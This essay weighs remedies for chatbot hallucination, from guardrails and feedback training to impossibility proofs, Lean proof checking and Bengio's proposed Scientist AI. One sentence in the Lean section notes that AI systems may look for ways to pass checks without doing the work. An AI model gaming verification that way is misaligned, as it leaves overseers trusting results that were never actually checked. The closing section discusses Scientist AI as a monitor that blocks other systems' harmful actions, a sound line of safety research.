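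Some defenders of guardrails accept much of this description. In Machine Learning Times' *Our Last Hope Before The AI Bubble Detonates*, the consultant Eric Siegel calls the work of adding guardrails "whack-a-mole" but still recommends it. His example is Isa, an assistant from the communications company Twilio. Its growing list of guardrails stops it from giving made-up web addresses, quoting wrong prices or promising to check with its legal team. People approve each new guardrail and review the replies the guardrails hold back. Siegel expects this work to shrink but never to end for ambitious systems. He gives no error rates for Isa.

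### How well the charge fits each remedy

| | Acts only after an error | Covers only known kinds of error | Leaves the source unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Grounding check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vote | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human feedback training | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The criticism that these remedies are patches fits guardrails best. A rule about refund dates won't catch an invented restocking fee, and after a shop blocks one false promise, the model is as likely as before to write another. But the criticism is only partly true of some guardrails. Constrained decoding prevents malformed records instead of catching them, and a grounding check would flag the restocking fee the first time it appeared, because the shop's policy doesn't mention one.

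A vote doesn't need a list of known errors either. It can remove any mistake, even one nobody has seen before, unless most of the voters share it. Sigloch and Benzmüller raise a similar objection to checks that measure agreement among a model's own answers, because these checks inherit the model's biases.

Of the three remedies, human feedback training is the least like a patch. Raters judge answers that a model has already written, but the training changes the model before the next customer asks a question. It can also improve answers to questions that no rater has seen, though sometimes only a little. For example, OpenAI's training on impossible tasks had a large effect on similar tasks but a much smaller one on other unanswerable questions.

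Whether training can fix the cause of an error depends on the cause. Kalai and colleagues blame errors on both gaps in what a model can learn from its training text and scoring that rewards guessing. Rewarding a model for abstaining removes the incentive to guess, but the gaps in knowledge remain. Casper and colleagues consider other weaknesses, such as raters' inability to judge difficult work, impossible to fix within RLHF.

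Changing the model can also alter its answers to unrelated questions, whereas a guardrail that checks refund dates, for example, doesn't affect what a chatbot says about the stock market. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, describe DBOT, a system they built at New York University to value companies using language models. When OpenAI released a model that was supposed to be less sycophantic, Dhar and Sedoc found that its answers were also more pessimistic about financial markets, which they assume was an accident.

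### Inspecting quality into a product

The Futurium post takes its argument from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers in 1950. Deming told them to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", because inspectors find defects but don't prevent them. The post compares today's AI safety work to Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX. Boeing moved the engines forward, which changed how the plane flew, and compensated with software and pilot training, but two crashes killed 346 people.

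The comparison works well for a checker at the end of the line. In the earlier example, the shop's checker cut the share of wrong answers from 5% to 1.2%, but it also held back 950 good ones. A better model would have to make about 77% fewer errors to reach 1.2% without holding back any answers. If the shop could get such a model, Deming's advice would be right. But most shops buy their model from another company and can't change how it was made.

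The post's comparison to inspection fits human feedback training less well. An inspector throws out a faulty part without changing the machine that made it, whereas feedback training uses faulty answers to adjust the model, which is closer to what Deming recommended.

The post's author promotes an alternative called ATLAS, which is meant to stabilize a model's internal activity so that hallucinations never form. Anthropic's findings about invented facts in Claude Opus 5 suggest some reason to look inside models. But the post contains no test results for ATLAS, so there is no evidence yet for its promise of models that are "architecturally incapable" of such failures.

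In a comment on Futurium, a reader named Remy Wehrung replies that mature high-risk industries rely on several layers of protection. They design for safety, monitor the system in operation and keep overseeing it afterwards. Aviation also uses layers, and careful design, backup systems and certification have made most airliners very safe. The shop's numbers support combining layers. If the better model made errors in 1.2% of its drafts and the shop kept the checker, only about 0.3% of delivered answers would be wrong, assuming the checker still caught the same share of errors. However, the better model's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

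### Logic inside the model

D'Avila Garcez's own proposal is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply rules and logic from outside the model, whereas d'Avila Garcez wants to use them during training. In each round of a repeated cycle, developers extract rules from a partly trained network, use logic to check what it has learned, and put the corrected rules back into a smaller network before training it further.

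In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, d'Avila Garcez gives the example of "larger than". If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. A network trained only on examples may get this wrong for unfamiliar objects. Once developers have extracted the rule, it applies to towers of blocks, numbers or planets. He argues that writing requirements in logic is safer than hoping that tests or human feedback "will catch every bug".

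If the method worked for large language models, it would answer all three parts of the charge, because it would act before the error, cover cases nobody had listed and change the model itself. But the examples in these articles are mostly narrow. It is easy to write a rule about sizes or refund dates, but hard to write one for giving sensible advice on a difficult letter. Someone also has to connect the rule to ordinary language, which was the weak point of the refund rule. D'Avila Garcez himself says that eliminating hallucinations from current models is very hard and perhaps impossible.

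His claim in 2025 that performance was levelling off has not held up. In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, all from one internal model. These results don't refute his complaint about reliability, because a model can solve harder problems and still invent a source.

### Are errors unavoidable?

Russinovich, Salem and colleagues argue in *The Price of Intelligence*, published in the magazine *ACM Queue*, that there is "no simple 'fix'" for hallucination because it follows from how language models work. A model may recall a fact in only 99% of runs, or for most wordings of a question but not all. If it begins its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No", it may go on to invent a reason. The training text also often contains more old information than new.

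They still recommend fact checks, votes among several models and human review, because they think developers can reduce hallucination, though not eliminate it.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, try to prove that nobody can eliminate it. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. Take any list of models that a computer program could generate, and a list of all possible questions. Then define the "true" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on:

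| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | yes |

Every model is now wrong at least once, however long the list. A small change makes each model wrong infinitely often. Define the true answer to question *i* as something that none of the first *i* models says. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, and model 100 from question 100. (This version needs questions with many possible answers, not just yes and no.)

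The proof is correct, but its assumptions limit what it says about a real chatbot:

- The truth can be anything that a program could compute, including answers chosen only to contradict the models. The proof shows that every model fails in some imaginable world, and that world may have nothing to do with the questions people ask.
- Each question has exactly one right answer, and any other answer counts as a hallucination.
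- The model learns only from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that also gets information from a database or another tool.
- The model must eventually answer some question it hasn't seen. If it always abstained on such questions, it would not hallucinate.

Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. To support this, they list several real tasks that models can't compute. One is to write out every string of *n* letters using a two-letter alphabet. When *n* is 40, there are more than a trillion strings, so no existing model could finish. The refund rule, by contrast, takes one subtraction and one comparison, and nothing in the theorem prevents a model from getting it right every time.

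The theorem also gives the critics less support than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues point out that a group of voting models is mathematically one larger model, so the theorem applies to it too. But they regard programmed guardrails and outside knowledge as potentially effective, because these supply information that the training examples don't. They conclude that no model should make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids and human control.

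No finite list of corrections can fix a model that always answers yes or no when asked whether a computer program will eventually stop rather than run forever. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) consider such questions in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer all of them correctly. If the model were wrong about only a million programs, someone could store the right answers for those and use the model for the rest, which would give a program that Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. A model can still avoid false answers by saying "I don't know" when it can't tell.

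### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose half of all customers ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. If a model is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others, only about one customer in a million gets a wrong answer.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that training can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as a developer likes, if the training data are good and plentiful enough and the developer knows something about how long users' questions will be. They argue that if a real chatbot hallucinates often, the cause is its data or training method, not the limit established by the diagonal proof.

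Their theorem also has a practical limitation, because it assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another. In the worst case, a model can't work out an unfamiliar answer from familiar ones, so its training data must cover nearly everything users are likely to ask. No company could collect that much data for a general chatbot, though a shop might for one that only answers questions about refunds.

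The two theorems therefore don't contradict each other, and neither gives an error rate for an actual product. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) do estimate a rate under idealized conditions, but they warn that, despite the title, their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A later bound from Kalai and colleagues links errors on birthdays to facts that appear only once in the training text. That bound is more useful to a developer than a proof that some error must exist, or than Vassilev's theorem that any guardrails can be defeated by some attack.

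*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) criticizes arguments from special cases, because developers could add any finite set of counterexamples to the training data. It argues more broadly that if the range of tasks has no limit, a system that learns from past examples will sometimes generalize wrongly. This seems right, but it applies to every learner, including a human employee who takes over from the chatbot, so it gives no reason to prefer one remedy to another.

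### A limited task has fewer ways to fail

The shop's refund chatbot doesn't need to answer every possible question. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) base their defence of targeted fixes on this point. They agree with critics that, in open-ended use, no finite list of fixes is enough if new kinds of failure keep appearing that earlier fixes don't cover, which is nearly true by definition. But a refund chatbot has the same policy, the same forms and similar customers every day, so they expect its failures to repeat.

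Arbuzov and colleagues collect evidence from earlier studies. One study sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories and found that a few categories accounted for most of the errors. In another, two types of error made up 86% of the failures of 14 models on a set of programming problems. The 86% figure is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two types, AssertionError, usually means only that a program's output failed a test, which can happen for many reasons. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge more generally that researchers choose the categories and that nobody has measured how well the categories match the underlying causes.

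To estimate how many fixes a task needs, they rank *C* kinds of error from most to least common and assume that fixing the top *m* removes this share of the errors:

$$\text{share removed} \approx \frac{\ln m}{\ln C}$$

A few fixes bring a large improvement, but high reliability requires nearly all of them. With 17 kinds, five fixes remove 57% of the errors and ten remove 81%. If a model gets 5% of its difficult decisions wrong, ten fixes lower that to about 0.9%, and reaching 0.1% would take all 17.

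The rare kinds also take a long time to find. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of kinds discovered grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. They estimate that finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures, and ten more about 220 times as many. If the shop found its first batch in one month, it would take 15 months in total to find five more and over 18 years to find ten more, though errors that rare won't affect many customers.

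Much of this rests on assumption. The growth rate is an estimate based on totals in existing studies, and no one has tracked how quickly new kinds of failure appear in a single task. The idea that a limited task has a limited number of kinds of failure is also unproven. The list is only good while the task stays the same. If the shop starts selling abroad or changes its policy, new failures can appear that the old fixes don't cover.

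Their evidence does support the second part of the charge in one respect. Letting a model run its calculations as computer code raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, but the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problems, which running code doesn't fix. A developer working on a limited task can move on to the next kind of error and expect to make progress, but a general chatbot may always have another kind left to fix.

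### Rules on how people use the system

Dhar and Sedoc doubt that the technology will ever come with firm guarantees, and would rather regulate how people use it. When DBOT, which imitates the methods of finance professor Aswath Damodaran, values the same company several times, about two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of the average. Damodaran himself gives the same answer each time unless he has new information. Dhar and Sedoc consider a 7% spread tolerable for valuing companies, but would trust the system much less if it were 30%. A wide spread might even be welcome in house design.

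They want rules that fit each use, such as disclosure of the expected variation in financial applications or age checks for AI companions. Such rules don't require the impossible from a general model. A shop could apply the same idea by letting its chatbot explain the refund policy but leaving refund decisions to a program or an employee. The chatbot would still make mistakes, but they would no longer commit the shop to a refund.

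Variation is a poor measure of accuracy, however. A chatbot that always counts the 30 days from delivery gives the same wrong answer every time. A disclosure rule would need to cover how often the answers are right as well as how much they vary. Rules on use also depend on the other remedies, because a regulator can't decide whether a system is good enough for medical advice without knowing how often its errors get past the checks.

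### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics has a check that doesn't depend on a list of known errors. People or AI models can write a theorem and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. In *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, explains that other programs can check the same proofs independently. He mentions two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who settled a $1,000 prize problem of Paul Erdős with a Lean proof that ChatGPT had written. Any mistakes ChatGPT made along the way didn't matter, because a faulty proof would not have passed.

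OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows the difference proof checking makes. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error, a mistake that a reader can miss but a proof checker would catch. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page reports that the error was in one paper and that the other two relied on its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, in some cases to repair a proof.

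By the critics' standards, a proof checker is a patch because it inspects a proof after a model has written it and leaves the model unchanged. Yet it can guarantee a correct proof because it rejects every invalid step, including kinds of mistake that nobody has thought of. This suggests that catching every mistake matters more than when the check happens or whether it changes the model. Checking finished answers is enough if the checker misses nothing and the user can do without the answers it rejects.

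The checker can't verify that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. According to the Xena post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could wrongly conclude that its main result had been checked.

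Even when the code aims at the right theorem, the translation can go wrong. *FormalRx* (2026) sorts such mistakes into 28 categories, including some catch-alls. If the translator leaves out a condition or defines a term too narrowly, the kernel may correctly verify a proof of a different statement. The Xena post adds that Lean itself has had a fault that affected the soundness of its checks, and that AI systems may look for ways to pass without doing the work. It recommends further tests for AI-written code, but nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes a large formalization effort but warns that a hasty one could do lasting damage.

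The refund program has the same weakness, so people have to check separately that its dates and time limit are right. This is often much easier than checking every answer, because the shop has one policy and thousands of customers.

### Scientist AI and open-ended questions

Most questions have no formal statement to check. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed with colleagues in 2025 a system that they call Scientist AI. It is meant to explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The other part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

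$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data})\; P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, theory})$$

Suppose the shop's policy allows "refunds within 30 days" but doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. A customer bought a kettle 40 days ago and received it 25 days ago. The system uses the shop's other documents to assign an 80% probability to counting from the purchase and 20% to counting from the delivery. The customer gets a refund only if the 30 days begin at delivery, so the system reports a 20% chance that the shop will allow one. An ordinary language model with the same uncertainty might answer "yes" in one run out of five and "no" in the other four, with confident wording each time.

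The design also treats a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, not automatically as a fact. If many customers claim online that the shop gives 60 days, the system should evaluate possible explanations for the claim. A model trained to imitate text would tend to repeat it.

Scientist AI is the most direct answer to the third part of the charge, since its aim is to estimate what is true rather than to imitate text or please raters, the aims that cause trouble. It resembles the calibration-reward training that Damani and colleagues tested, but that method needs an answer key, and Scientist AI is meant to work where none exists.

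Getting the probabilities right is difficult. No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum, and its approximation may be wrong for unfamiliar questions. The system can also leave out the true theory. If the shop has just shortened its limit to 14 days and none of the theories allows for that, the system will wrongly put the chance that a customer can return a kettle bought 20 days ago at 100%. Developers can test the probabilities against known outcomes, but the outcome of advice on a career change may take years to appear or never be clear. The 2025 proposal is a research plan and reports no working system that overcomes these problems.

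Even a perfectly calibrated system could not answer many questions with certainty. If the evidence makes an answer only 60% likely, the system should report 60%, and someone still has to decide what to do. A shop, for example, might send more customers to an employee.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the probability was too high. The source of the other system's errors would remain, so this would still be inspection. But the main weakness of the fixed rules that developers use now is that they need a list of known harms, and Scientist AI wouldn't need one.
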